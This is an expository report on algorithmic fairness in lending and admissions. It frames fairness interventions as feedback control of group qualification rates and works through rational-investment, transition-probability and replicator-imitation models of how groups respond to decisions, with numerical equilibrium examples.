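# Fairness Interventions as Feedback Control of Group Qualification Rates

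## Qualification rates, fairness criteria and feedback

Many banks, employers and universities score applicants with a statistical model and accept those who score high enough. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such decisions treat different groups acceptably, and for most of the field's history they judged each batch of decisions on its own. Fewer have studied how these decisions affect later applicants, and whether a decision-maker can control that effect to make initially unequal groups equal.

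For example, a bank might serve two communities, A and B, and retrain its credit model every year on its repayment records. Each spring it sets the minimum score for a loan. Over the following months, people in both communities see who got a loan and how those borrowers fared. Some then look for better-paid work or start to build a credit history, while others decide that good credit is not worth the trouble. These choices change how many of next year's applicants can repay, which changes the repayment records and, in turn, the retrained model and the minimum score.

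The outline of this example comes from *Unintended Selection* (2021), in which Raab and Liu proposed treating fairness rules as control policies for this kind of loop. Explaining their proposal requires some terms from the study of fairness and some from engineering.

### Thresholds and fairness criteria

An applicant is qualified if they would achieve the outcome the model is meant to predict, which for a loan is repayment. A group's qualification rate, written s, is the share of its members who are qualified, and the qualification gap is the difference between two groups' rates. The bank cannot see whether an applicant is qualified when it decides, so it uses a score and accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold.

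If the bank uses one threshold for everybody and wants the largest immediate gain, it follows what is known as a group-blind rule. Raab and Liu prove that its best threshold φ then solves

q₁(φ) / q₀(φ) = ξ · (1 − s̄) / s̄

where q₁ and q₀ describe how common each score is among qualified and unqualified people, s̄ is the qualification rate of the whole population, and ξ is the cost of accepting an unqualified applicant divided by the cost of rejecting a qualified one. Suppose the two errors cost the same, so that ξ = 1. With 45% of all applicants qualified, the bank accepts scores that are at least 1.22 times as common among the qualified as among the unqualified. If the overall rate rises to 60%, a ratio of 0.67 is enough, and the threshold falls.

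The equation does not include group membership, so two communities of equal size with qualification rates of 60% and 30% give the bank the same threshold as two communities at 45% each. If the bank could set a separate gain-maximising threshold for each community (the group-specific optimum), it would require a ratio of 0.67 in the community at 60% and 2.33 in the community at 30%. It would therefore be much stricter with the community that has fewer qualified people.

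The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 applicants from each community. The first two columns show the results when the bank applies a single threshold to both communities. The last two show the results for the same people after the bank makes the threshold stricter in A and looser in B until it accepts equally many from each.

| | A, one threshold | B, one threshold | A, equal acceptance | B, equal acceptance |
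|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 600 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Accepted among the qualified | 480 (80%) | 240 (80%) | 420 (70%) | 260 (87%) |
| Accepted among the unqualified | 80 (20%) | 140 (20%) | 50 (12.5%) | 210 (30%) |
| All accepted | 560 (56%) | 380 (38%) | 470 (47%) | 470 (47%) |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 86% | 63% | 89% | 55% |

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, or Pr(accepted | A) = Pr(accepted | B). Under the single threshold, these rates differ by 18 percentage points, while the adjusted thresholds make them equal. Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal acceptance rates among qualified people and also among unqualified people, so Pr(accepted | Y = y, A) = Pr(accepted | Y = y, B) for both y = 1 (qualified) and y = 0 (unqualified). Only the single threshold meets this criterion. Equality of opportunity keeps only the condition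 for y = 1, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever community they come from.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the last two criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) to remedy two faults in demographic parity. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever qualification rates differ. A bank that could foresee every repayment would accept 600 people from A and 300 from B, which violates demographic parity.

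In the example, the bank satisfies either both equality of opportunity and equalized odds or neither, because qualified people have the same spread of scores in both communities, and so do unqualified people. To accept qualified people at equal rates, the bank must use the same threshold for both communities, which also equalises acceptance rates among the unqualified. But Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, let the spread of scores among equally qualified people differ between groups. A bank may then need two thresholds to achieve equality of opportunity, and can still accept unqualified people at unequal rates.

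Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. The criteria are therefore easy to check from a single year's table, but they don't take into account what happens the next year.

### Fair decisions and equal futures

The top row of the table is 600 and 300 under both policies. Moving the thresholds changes who gets a loan this year, but it does not turn any of B's 700 unqualified applicants into people who would repay. Qualification rates can become equal only if the population changes, and the bank's decisions can contribute to that change only through how people respond to them.

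Raab and Liu therefore separate "normative present fairness", which covers criteria like the three above, from long-term fairness, in which the underlying causes of unequal outcomes become equal over time. In their model, those causes are the qualification rates. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) had formally defined a similar goal in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*. They call a policy equalizing if |s_A[t] − s_B[t]| tends to zero as the number of rounds t grows, whatever rates the two groups start from. This definition is demanding because a policy that closes small gaps but leaves large ones open does not meet it.

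A rate measured among applicants can also change merely because different people apply, which has little to do with equality. Mouzannar and colleagues distinguish this from a change in the pool that reflects a change in society. If 400 of B's unqualified applicants stayed away next year, 300 of the remaining 600 would be qualified. B's measured rate would rise from 30% to 50% even though no one in the community had become better able to repay.

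Fairness in the first sense also doesn't reliably produce equality in the second. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied a single round of lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score and default lowers it. They found that demographic parity and equality of opportunity could each raise, lower or not change the disadvantaged group's average score. The table suggests why, since equal acceptance gives B 20 more borrowers who repay and 70 more who default.

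One response is to apply the fairness requirement to people's later condition instead of to the decisions. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) does this with average scores, which requires the decision-maker to invest in the group with the lower average. In that paper, scores change while the link between score and qualification stays fixed. Raab and Liu instead fix the distribution of scores among qualified and among unqualified people, and let the qualification rates change.

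### From a thermostat to a bank

Engineers have standard terms for controlling a system that changes over time. In a heated room, the state is the temperature, the control input is the heater's power, and the target is the temperature set on the dial. A heater on a timer works in open loop because it runs for the same hours regardless of the room's temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and switching the heater according to the error, which is the difference between the measurement and the target.

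The advantage shows when conditions differ from what the designer expected. Boyd's *Feedback control systems*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the example of a heater that should bring a metal plate to 150°F. An open-loop controller calculates the power by assuming that the surroundings are at 70°F. If they are at 65°F, the plate ends up 5°F too cold. With a sensor, the controller can supply 10 extra watts for every degree by which the plate falls short. This reduces the shortfall to about 0.45°F, and the controller needs no information about the surroundings. The 10 watts per degree is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error of a given size. Feedback also has drawbacks. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, sensor errors feed into the system, and badly designed feedback can make a stable system unstable.

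For the bank, the state is the pair of qualification rates (s_A, s_B), and the control inputs are the thresholds. Repayment records serve as the sensor, and a factory closure affecting group B would be a disturbance. If the aim is long-term fairness, the target is a qualification gap of zero. The bank would be working in open loop if it fixed a five-year schedule of thresholds in advance, and in closed loop if it measured the gap each year and set its thresholds accordingly.

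An ordinary bank that retrains its model every year already has a feedback loop, but its target is profit, and its single threshold responds only to the overall qualification rate s̄. This is like a thermostat that reads the average temperature of two rooms, so one room can stay cold indefinitely while the average is right.

Fixed fairness constraints are harder to classify. A fixed constraint is a requirement or penalty, such as demographic parity, that the bank adds to its objective and keeps the same in every round, though the thresholds can change. In the version Zhang and colleagues analyse, the institution maximises its immediate gain each round subject to the constraint. The resulting thresholds depend only on the current qualification rates, which makes this feedback by an engineer's definition. For example, if B's rate rises from 30% to 40%, the bank has to recompute both thresholds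 to keep acceptance rates equal.

The equal-acceptance constraint sets the distance between the two groups' thresholds so that their acceptance rates match, whether that narrows or widens the gap in their qualification rates. Nobody designed it to steer that gap. It is like requiring two radiators to give off equal heat, rather than keeping two rooms equally warm. Zhang and colleagues find that the same constraint can promote equality or worsen disparity, depending on how people respond and on how scores differ between the groups.

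Raab and Liu observe that every fairness intervention selects a future path for the population, whether or not its designers intend it. On that view, it makes sense to choose an intervention for the path it selects. Their feedback rule measures the current qualification gap and moves the groups' thresholds apart by an amount that grows with the gap and with a gain, ε. The rule violates equalized odds while the gap lasts, which Raab and Liu accept as a tradeoff. It is not obvious in advance which group should face the stricter threshold. A loan may give someone the means to become or stay creditworthy, but easy approval may also weaken the incentive to do so. A group's response direction is whether a stricter threshold raises or lowers its later qualification rate. A controller designed for the wrong direction pushes the groups further apart.

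The rule is supported by a theorem about small adjustments near a stable equilibrium (a state to which the system returns after a small disturbance) and by simulations of two equally large groups. People in the model copy whatever seems to work well for others in their own group, a process that the replicator equation describes, and never learn from the other group. Raab and Liu call this last assumption their most tenuous.

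Control engineers have since taken up the subject. *Fair-MPC* (2023) built two principles, equality and equity, into a feedback controller for several agents competing for a limited resource, and noted how little work had put fairness "into loop". De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, contrast fairness at each step with fairness over time, and argue that one-off corrections may fail because the loop keeps running and can bring the disparity back. A paper can use control vocabulary without aiming for equal qualification rates. *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (2025) describes threshold decisions in lending as a closed loop, but aims for high long-run utility with few violations of constraints such as demographic parity.

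### Kinds of feedback loop

A lending decision can affect later decisions by several routes. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 27 papers and sorted these routes into five types by the part of the process that a decision affects. In a sampling loop, rejections discourage people from applying. In an individual loop, the decision changes a person's real ability to repay. A feature loop changes only what the bank can observe, such as the credit score. An outcome loop changes the result that the bank was trying to predict. For example, charging a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely. An ML model loop changes the training data, because the bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to.

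Some of these loops have a strategic form, which Pagan and colleagues call "adversarial" without implying malice. In the strategic version of the feature loop, for example, an applicant might open several credit lines to raise a credit score without becoming better able to repay.

Raab and Liu's model includes only the individual loop. In the model, everyone applies every year, the relation between qualification and score never changes, and the bank knows the true odds of repayment at each score. These assumptions make the mathematics tractable, but a real lender may face all five loops at once.

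In control theory, a positive feedback loop amplifies the effect of an input and a negative loop dampens it, so the terms don't mean "good" and "bad". Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles, and where. In their simulation of a recommender system with 1,000 users, a sampling loop cut one group from 504 users to 89 and then held it there, a stable but very unequal outcome. A feature loop in the same study removed an initial error in how the system measured that group's interests.

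The ML model loop makes the qualification gap harder to control because it distorts the measurement of that gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem, noting that an unbiased estimate of disparity is hard to get when outcomes are visible for only some people. The last row of the table shows how large the distortion can be. Under the single threshold, 86% of A's borrowers and 63% of B's repay, a gap of about 23 points when the true gap is 30. After the switch to equal acceptance, the same calculation gives 34 points, although the applicants are the same. A bank that fed those raw repayment shares into a feedback rule would be reacting partly to its own last adjustment.

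## Modelling how groups respond to decisions

Even if a bank can measure the qualification gap without error, it needs a response model to know which way to move its thresholds. A response model is a rule that gives next round's qualification rates from this round's rates and decisions. The literature has three main response models, which differ in what people know and in how much of one round's rate carries over into the next. From the same starting point, they can predict that a gap closes at once, closes over several years or never closes.

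Community A starts with 60% qualified and community B with 30%. Under the single-threshold policy from the earlier table, the bank accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both communities.

### Rational investment

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents the oldest of the three models, which comes from labour economics. In it, employers decide whom to assign to a demanding job. They see each worker's group and a noisy test result, but not whether the worker can do the job. Workers become able to do it by investing beforehand, for example by working hard at school, at a cost c that varies from person to person.

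In the terms of the loan example, a person invests if the cost is no greater than the expected benefit b, which depends on the threshold φ:

c ≤ b(φ) = ω · [Pr(accepted | qualified) − Pr(accepted | unqualified)]

Here ω is the value of being accepted. If G(c) is the share of a group whose cost is at most c, the group's next qualification rate is

next s = G(b(φ))

In the test case, qualifying raises the chance of a loan from 20% to 80%, so the benefit is 0.6ω. If costs are spread evenly between zero and ω, 60% of people find the investment worthwhile. This share is the same in both communities because they face the same threshold, and B's rate doubles in a single round. The current rate does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so it affects the next round's rate only through the threshold the bank chooses.

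People gain little by qualifying when the threshold is so low that everyone gets a loan or so high that nobody does. As the threshold rises between these extremes, the benefit of qualifying rises to a single peak and then falls, and the share of people who invest in qualifying rises and falls with it. The peak is at the threshold score that is equally common among qualified and unqualified people. A stricter threshold therefore raises the qualification rate below the peak and lowers it above the peak. If a group-blind bank loses as much by rejecting a qualified applicant as by lending to an unqualified one, its threshold would be above the peak when 45% of all applicants are qualified and below it when 60% are, so the effect of a stricter threshold can reverse as the population changes.

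A gap between otherwise identical groups lasts only if the decision-maker holds them to different standards and each standard produces the qualification rate that justifies it. Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test that has three possible results. Only qualified workers pass, only unqualified workers fail, and some of each get an unclear result. Suppose that 30% of qualified and 20% of unqualified workers get the unclear result, and that an employer loses three times as much from an unqualified worker in the demanding job as it gains from a qualified one. The employer then profits from accepting workers with unclear results only if more than two thirds of their group is qualified.

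Let costs range evenly from 0 to 1 and let the job be worth 0.9. If employers accept a group's unclear results, qualifying raises a worker's chances of getting the job from 20% to 100%. The benefit is 0.72, so 72% invest, which is enough to justify the lenient standard. If employers reject unclear results, qualifying raises the chances from zero to 70%. The benefit is then 0.63, so only 63% invest, which is low enough to justify the strict standard. Two groups with the same abilities and costs can therefore stay at 72% and 63% indefinitely, even though employers' beliefs about both are accurate.

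A rule that treated equal test results equally would end this gap, because both groups would invest at the same rate. Coate and Loury also consider a group with higher costs, perhaps because of worse schooling. Fewer of its members would invest even under a common standard, so the rule would not end a gap caused by unequal costs.

It is debatable how often more than one self-confirming standard exists. When Raab and Liu reproduced the model for comparison, they remarked that they had to choose a suitable distribution of costs to get several. But Coate and Loury prove that, under mild conditions, at least two self-confirming rates above zero exist whenever the better job is valuable enough to workers or a qualified worker is valuable enough to employers. Not every such rate is stable, and they acknowledge that guaranteeing more than one stable rate takes further assumptions.

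### Transition probabilities

Zhang and colleagues leave people's reasoning out of the model. They describe each group by four probabilities, written T with two subscripts. The first subscript is 1 if a person is qualified now and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the institution accepts that person and 0 if it rejects them. Each T is the chance that such a person will be qualified in the next round. Averaging over acceptances and rejections gives

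g0 = T00 · Pr(rejected | unqualified) + T01 · Pr(accepted | unqualified)

g1 = T10 · Pr(rejected | qualified) + T11 · Pr(accepted | qualified)

next s = g0 · (1 − s) + g1 · s

g0 is the share of unqualified people who become qualified, and g1 is the share of qualified people who remain so. Raab and Liu, who also simulated a model of this kind, set T00 = 0.2, T01 = 0.5, T10 = 0.1 and T11 = 0.8. With these values and the test case's acceptance rates, g0 is 0.26 and g1 is 0.66. Group A's qualification rate then falls from 60% to 50%, and group B's rises from 30% to 38%.

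With these values, getting a loan raises an unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified from 0.2 to 0.5, and a qualified person's chance of staying qualified from 0.1 to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call this the "leg-up" effect, and it dominates when T01 ≥ T00 and T11 ≥ T10. When both inequalities are reversed, the "lack of motivation" effect dominates, and accepted people make less effort to become or remain qualified. A stricter threshold lowers the later qualification rate in the leg-up case and raises it in the lack-of-motivation case.

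Acceptance may also help unqualified people while making qualified people complacent, or do the opposite. Zhang and colleagues warn that in either case, small changes in the probabilities or the score distributions can reverse a conclusion.

If both communities have the same four probabilities, the same threshold and the same score distributions, they also share g0 and g1. Subtracting B's equation from A's then gives

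next gap = (g1 − g0) · current gap

In the test case the multiplier is 0.4, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 12, and then to about 5 if acceptance rates stay the same. Moving the threshold changes the multiplier, but with these probabilities its absolute value never exceeds 0.6, so the gap still shrinks toward zero. This is true for any set of transition probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Raab and Liu likewise note that a disparity cannot persist when groups have the same transition probabilities.

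A lasting gap under a group-blind rule therefore requires the groups to differ in something besides their starting rates. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, an unqualified person whom the institution rejects has a 40% chance of qualifying by the next round in the first group and a 10% chance in the second. A qualified person whom it accepts has a 90% chance of staying qualified in the first group and a 70% chance in the second. In both groups, unqualified people it accepts and qualified people it rejects have a 50% chance of being qualified in the next round. At the test case's acceptance rates, the first group's qualification rate would settle at 70% and the second's at about 35%, whatever their starting rates.

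Such differences need not be inherent. According to Zhang and colleagues, each transition probability T may combine willingness to make an effort, the burden of that effort and the strength of community support. In their college admissions example, richer applicants can afford to do more to improve their test scores after a rejection. Different score distributions can also sustain a gap between groups with identical transition probabilities, because a biased test gives equally qualified people different chances of acceptance.

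### Imitation

Raab and Liu wanted to explain lasting gaps between groups without assuming that the groups differ in anything except size and starting qualification rate. The people in their model cannot work out the expected benefit of qualifying, so they look at others. For example, someone may see that a friend built up a credit history, got a loan and now runs a small business, and decide to do the same. But if their neighbours got loans without being qualified and seem to have done well from speculation, they may conclude that qualifying is a waste of effort.

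People copy a behaviour more often if it appears successful and if many others already practise it. Raab and Liu cite a proof by Björnerstedt and Weibull that copying of this kind leads to the replicator equation, which they use in the form

next s = s · W1 / (W1 · s + W0 · (1 − s))

W1 is the average success of qualified people and W0 that of unqualified people. Each is an average over acceptance and rejection, weighted by how often each happens:

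W1 = U11 · Pr(accepted | qualified) + U10 · Pr(rejected | qualified)

W0 = U01 · Pr(accepted | unqualified) + U00 · Pr(rejected | unqualified)

The payoffs U, with subscripts in the same order as for T, measure how strongly an outcome leads others to copy the behaviour behind it. This may or may not match its value in money. Raab and Liu's main simulation uses the following values:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
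|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | U00 = 0.1 | U01 = 5.5 |
| Qualified | U10 = 0.5 | U11 = 1.0 |

An unqualified person with a loan thus counts as more than five times as successful as a qualified person with one. Raab and Liu chose these payoffs so that the average qualification rate would have a single stable value under a group-blind rule.

In the test case, W1 is 0.90 and W0 is 1.18, so being unqualified is more advantageous and becomes more common. Group A's qualification rate falls from 60% to 53.4%, and group B's falls from 30% to 24.6%. If the bank were stricter and accepted 70% of qualified and 12.5% of unqualified applicants, W1 would be 0.85 and W0 about 0.78, and qualification rates would rise instead.

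A stricter threshold does not always have this effect. It makes qualification relatively more successful only as long as

q₁(φ) / q₀(φ) < (U01 − U00) / (U11 − U10)

where the left-hand side is again how much more common the threshold score is among qualified people. The right-hand side compares what acceptance is worth to unqualified and to qualified people. For the payoffs above it is 10.8, and in Raab and Liu's simulation a group-blind bank would exceed it only if fewer than about 7% of all applicants were qualified. In the rational investment model, acceptance is worth ω to everyone, so the right-hand side is 1, which gives the peak described earlier. Another of Raab and Liu's settings gives unqualified people 0.5 whether or not they get a loan, while a loan raises the success of qualified people from 0.1 to 1.5. The right-hand side is then zero, and a stricter threshold always discourages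 qualification. A bank that adopts the replicator equation has therefore not yet settled the response direction, which depends on the payoffs.

A gap can last because neither community copies the other and because scores depend only on qualification, which makes W1 and W0 the same in both under one threshold. The consequence is easiest to see in terms of odds, s/(1 − s). Rearranging the replicator equation gives

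next odds = current odds · W1 / W0

Each round multiplies both communities' odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. A starts with odds of 1.5 and B with 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. One round later, the odds are 1.14 and 0.33, and the ratio is still 3.5. The gap in percentage points can change. If A rose to 90%, for example, B would be at 72%. But the gap can disappear only if both rates approach 0% or both approach 100%. Raab and Liu prove that a gap never closes in a finite number of rounds, and that it persists in the limit if the system approaches an equilibrium between those extremes.

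In the transition model, a fixed share of B's unqualified people becomes qualified after each type of decision, however few qualified people they know. With imitation, a community with few qualified members has few examples to copy, and neither community has a reason to change once the two behaviours are equally successful.

Raab and Liu conjecture that even fairly weak copying between groups would lead to equality in their main setting. A small calculation supports this. Suppose two communities of equal size have reached the point where W1 = W0, and each year 2% of each community adopt the behaviour of a random person from the other. The gap then shrinks by 4% a year and halves in about 17 years. The claim that the gap is permanent therefore depends on the groups being closed, though a gap that lasts for decades may be nearly as bad for the people living with it.

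### General response functions

Mouzannar and colleagues avoid committing to a particular mechanism. Their equation is

next s = s · f1(a0, a1) + (1 − s) · f0(a0, a1)

where a1 is the share of the whole group that is both qualified and accepted, and a0 the share that is unqualified and accepted. The functions f1 and f0 give the chances of staying and of becoming qualified. They can take almost any smooth form but are the same for both groups, and neither group responds directly to what happens in the other.

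Two communities with identical response functions can still respond differently, because their members see different shares of qualified people with loans. In the test case, 48% of A's members are qualified and have a loan, compared with 24% of B's. If seeing such people encourages others to qualify, A may keep its high qualification rate while B's stays low. Mouzannar and colleagues show that groups can remain apart when the response functions allow several stable rates and the groups start close to different ones. Raab and Liu describe their imitation model as a special case of this framework. The framework is general enough to be useful for proving what could happen, but a bank would have to estimate two unknown functions before it could make a forecast.

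### Choosing a model

The three specific models give quite different forecasts for the test case:

| Response model | A next year | B next year | Gap next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational investment | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Transition probabilities | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Imitation | 53.4% | 24.6% | about 29 points |

The rates depend on the parameters, but each model produces a pattern that does not. If the communities differ only in their starting rates and face one threshold, rational investment makes their rates equal after one round, shared transition probabilities shrink the gap every round, and imitation keeps the ratio of the odds constant. A bank that had used a single threshold for several years could look for these patterns in its records. It would need estimates that include rejected applicants and would have to rule out outside events. For example, a factory closure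 in B would change the ratio of the odds even if people only imitated each other.

The parameters are harder to obtain. Estimating T00 and T10 means finding out whether rejected applicants later became able to repay, which a lender's records don't show. Zhang and colleagues concede that transition probabilities can be "extremely hard to measure". Their lending simulation starts from real credit-score data, with repayment rates of 34% for African American and 76% for Caucasian borrowers, but they had to assume the transition probabilities and try a range of values. The investment model requires the distribution of private costs, which nobody observes directly, although a bank could infer part of it from how qualification rates vary with the threshold. Forecasting with the imitation model takes less information if the threshold stays the same, because the yearly change in a group's odds reveals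 W1/W0. Predicting the effect of a new threshold still requires the payoffs.

A long-lasting gap can arise from imitation between otherwise identical groups, from different transition probabilities, or from unequal costs, so the gap alone does not show which model is right. In the imitation model, closed groups that become equal stay equal under a group-blind rule, so a temporary intervention could be enough. If the groups' transition probabilities differ, their qualification rates will generally diverge again once the intervention ends. Raab and Liu exclude inherent differences because they want an equitable model, which is a reasonable starting point but not evidence that two actual communities face the same conditions.

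The choice of model also depends on how people find out what qualifying is worth. Rational investment suits a licensing exam with a published pass mark and well-known rewards better than a credit model whose threshold applicants never see. The sudden jumps in this model are less plausible. Mouzannar and colleagues argue that populations change gradually, and point to the share of Americans aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree. In 1967 it was 13% among men and 8% among women, and the gap did not close until about 2015, when the shares were 32% and 33%. Imitation builds in this inertia and seems to fit better where people learn mainly from friends and neighbours. Transition probabilities are the natural choice when a lender can follow individuals over time but has no good theory of why they change.

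The imitation model also assumes that people copy only members of their own group. Raab and Liu define groups by who copies whom, and they caution that categories such as race or sex may not match groups defined this way. A bank that records only those categories could find that its two "groups" contain many separate communities, or that people in one group often copy people in the other. Raab and Liu also leave open whether treating people differently by category might itself lead them to copy only others in their category.

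## Finding where the gap settles without intervention

To judge an intervention, a bank has to know what would happen without one. It can calculate this in the imitation model, where people copy whatever seems to work for others in their own group. Under a group-blind rule, the overall qualification rate usually moves to a value that doesn't depend on where it started, while the gap between the groups remains.

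The calculations below use Raab and Liu's main numerical setting, which has two groups of equal size. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for unqualified people and +1 for qualified people. Accepting an unqualified applicant costs the bank 0.8 times as much as rejecting a qualified one, so ξ = 0.8. The payoffs are again U00 = 0.1, U01 = 5.5, U10 = 0.5 and U11 = 1.0.

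### How the bank sets its threshold

A bank that wants the largest immediate gain accepts an applicant if rejection would cost it more on average. At the threshold, the two expected costs are equal, which happens when the odds that the applicant is qualified are exactly ξ. By Bayes' rule, the odds at score φ are the odds in the whole population multiplied by how much more common that score is among qualified people:

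s̄ / (1 − s̄) · q₁(φ) / q₀(φ) = ξ

Moving the population's odds to the other side gives the threshold equation from the start of the report, q₁(φ)/q₀(φ) = ξ(1 − s̄)/s̄. For the two bell curves, the ratio q₁(φ)/q₀(φ) is e^(2φ), so

φ = ½ · ln[0.8 · (1 − s̄) / s̄]

The threshold falls as the overall qualification rate s̄ rises, because an applicant with a given score is then more likely to be qualified. For example, a score of zero is equally common among qualified and unqualified people, so an applicant with that score is as likely to be qualified as the average applicant. The bank breaks even on an applicant whose odds of being qualified are 0.8, a probability of 44.4%. It therefore rejects an applicant with a score of zero if 43% of the population is qualified and accepts them if 45% is.

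The threshold is also the only link between the groups. A change in A's qualification rate changes s̄, which changes the threshold that B's members face.

### Where the rates stop moving

As long as a group contains both qualified and unqualified people, its qualification rate stops changing only when the two behaviours are equally successful, that is, when W1 = W0. In the main setting, these averages are

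W1 = 0.5 + 0.5 · Pr(accepted | qualified)

W0 = 0.1 + 5.4 · Pr(accepted | unqualified)

The two averages are equal, at about 0.917, when the threshold is about 0.031. The bank then accepts 83.4% of qualified and 15.1% of unqualified applicants. The threshold equation gives the overall qualification rate, s̄, at which a bank would choose this threshold. Since e^(2 × 0.031) is about 1.064, (1 − s̄)/s̄ must be 1.33, so s̄ is about 42.9%.

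The equilibrium threshold depends only on the payoffs and the score distributions. The bank's costs matter only in the second step. If both errors cost the same (ξ = 1), the threshold would still settle at 0.031, but the overall qualification rate would settle at 48.5%. A bank that becomes more worried about defaults is stricter at first, which makes qualifying more worthwhile. As more people qualify, the threshold drifts back to where it was.

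This calculation fixes only the average qualification rate, not the rate of each group. Any pair of rates that averages 42.9% is an equilibrium. Both groups could be at 42.9%, A could be at 55.8% and B at 30%, or A could be at 85.8% and B at zero. On a graph with one group's rate on each axis, these pairs form a straight line. With three groups they form a plane, and with more groups a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. If the groups differ in size, the average is weighted by size.

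### How many equilibria there are, and which are stable

Raab and Liu prove that at most two values of s̄ between 0% and 100% can be equilibria. A stricter threshold raises W1 − W0 only while q₁(φ)/q₀(φ) is below the limit that the payoffs set. That ratio rises steadily with the score, so the slope of W1 − W0 can change sign at most once, and W1 − W0 can cross zero at no more than two thresholds. The bank chooses each threshold at only one value of s̄.

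In the main setting, W1 − W0 crosses zero only once, at a threshold of 0.031. The difference is −4.5 when the bank accepts everybody. As the threshold rises, it climbs to a peak of about 0.54 and then falls towards 0.4.

If rejected unqualified people seem more successful, with U00 raised from 0.1 to 0.6, W1 − W0 crosses zero twice instead of once. It crosses on the way up at a threshold that corresponds to an overall qualification rate of 15.5%, and on the way down at one that corresponds to 2.4%.

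Only an equilibrium where W1 − W0 rises with the threshold can be stable. If s̄ drifts above the 15.5% equilibrium, the bank lowers its threshold, being unqualified becomes the more successful behaviour, and s̄ falls back. The 2.4% equilibrium is unstable. If s̄ drifts below it, the bank becomes stricter, but so few people get loans that the extra strictness makes qualifying even less worthwhile, and s̄ falls towards zero.

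In some settings, the only equilibrium between the extremes is unstable. For example, with the main setting's scores and costs and the earlier payoffs under which a stricter threshold always discourages qualification, the equilibrium is at 3.4%. Nearly everyone eventually becomes qualified if the starting rate is above that, and almost no one ends up qualified if it is below.

Two of these patterns are familiar from evolutionary game theory, where the replicator equation comes from. Leaving aside the case where nothing ever changes, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, list three outcomes for two competing behaviours in the standard version of the equation: one behaviour always wins, the two coexist stably, or the winner depends on the starting point. The main setting has stable coexistence, and in the setting with the 3.4% equilibrium the outcome depends on the starting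 point. The example with U00 = 0.6 fits none of the three. In the standard version, the payoff difference is a linear function of the shares and can cross zero only once, but here the bank's threshold makes it nonlinear.

An equilibrium can be unstable even when the rates are pulled back toward it, because they change in yearly steps and a step can overshoot. Each correction has to be less than twice the deviation, or the next deviation will be at least as large as the last. Zhang and colleagues prove that the transition model always has an equilibrium if the transitions and the threshold policy vary continuously with the qualification rates, but the rates may oscillate around it without converging.

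The main setting is well within the limit. Suppose A is at 55.8% and B at 30%, and something raises the overall rate by one point. The bank lowers its threshold by about 0.02, which reduces W1/W0 by about 2.5%. Because of this change, A loses about 0.63 points and B about 0.53 in the next round, so the average falls by 0.58 points. A disturbance to the average therefore shrinks by about 58% per round, and less than a tenth of it remains after three rounds. If both groups were at 42.9%, it would shrink by 62% per round. Inequality slows the recovery slightly because imitation changes a group most when its two behaviours are about equally common.

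### Why the gap remains

This recovery restores the average but not the two groups' separate rates. Hofbauer and Sigmund distinguish a stable point, near which a small disturbance stays small, from an attracting one, to which the system returns. Each equilibrium on the line is stable but not attracting. After a small disturbance, the system returns to the line, but not necessarily to the point it left.

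For example, suppose a factory closure lowers B's rate from 30% to 25% while A's is 55.8%. With fewer qualified applicants overall, the bank becomes stricter, which makes qualifying more worthwhile in both communities. The average returns to 42.9%, but B recovers only to 27.2%, while A, which suffered no shock, rises to 58.6% because of the bank's response. The gap widens from about 26 points to 31 and stays there even if the closure has no further effect.

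In the main setting, groups that start with qualification rates of 60% and 30% are at 58.7% and 28.9% after one year, and they settle at 57.8% and 28.1%. The gap of 30 points shrinks by only 0.3 points. These final rates follow from the constant ratio of the groups' odds, since only one pair of rates has both that ratio and an average of 42.9%.

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, showed that the yearly form of the replicator equation has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with the population's current shares as prior beliefs and success as evidence. If two people start with different odds on a hypothesis and see the same evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by the same number. Both may become more confident, but the ratio of their odds stays the same. A common threshold likewise gives both communities the same "evidence" about whether qualifying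 is worthwhile.

The arithmetic is simplest with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. Under a common threshold, each round shifts both groups' log-odds by the same amount, so both can rise or fall but the gap between them on this scale stays fixed. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, call log-odds the natural coordinates of the replicator equation, though they refer to its continuous-time form.

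The gap in percentage points can still vanish if both rates approach 0% or both approach 100%. This happens with the payoffs that produce the 3.4% equilibrium, but not in the main setting.

Groups that start equal stay equal, but only because the model contains no chance events. If nothing pulls the log-odds of two groups together, random shocks to either group accumulate. Suppose both communities start with a rate of 42.9%, and each year independent random shocks move each rate up or down by about 2.5 points. After 25 years, a gap of around 17 points would not be unusual.

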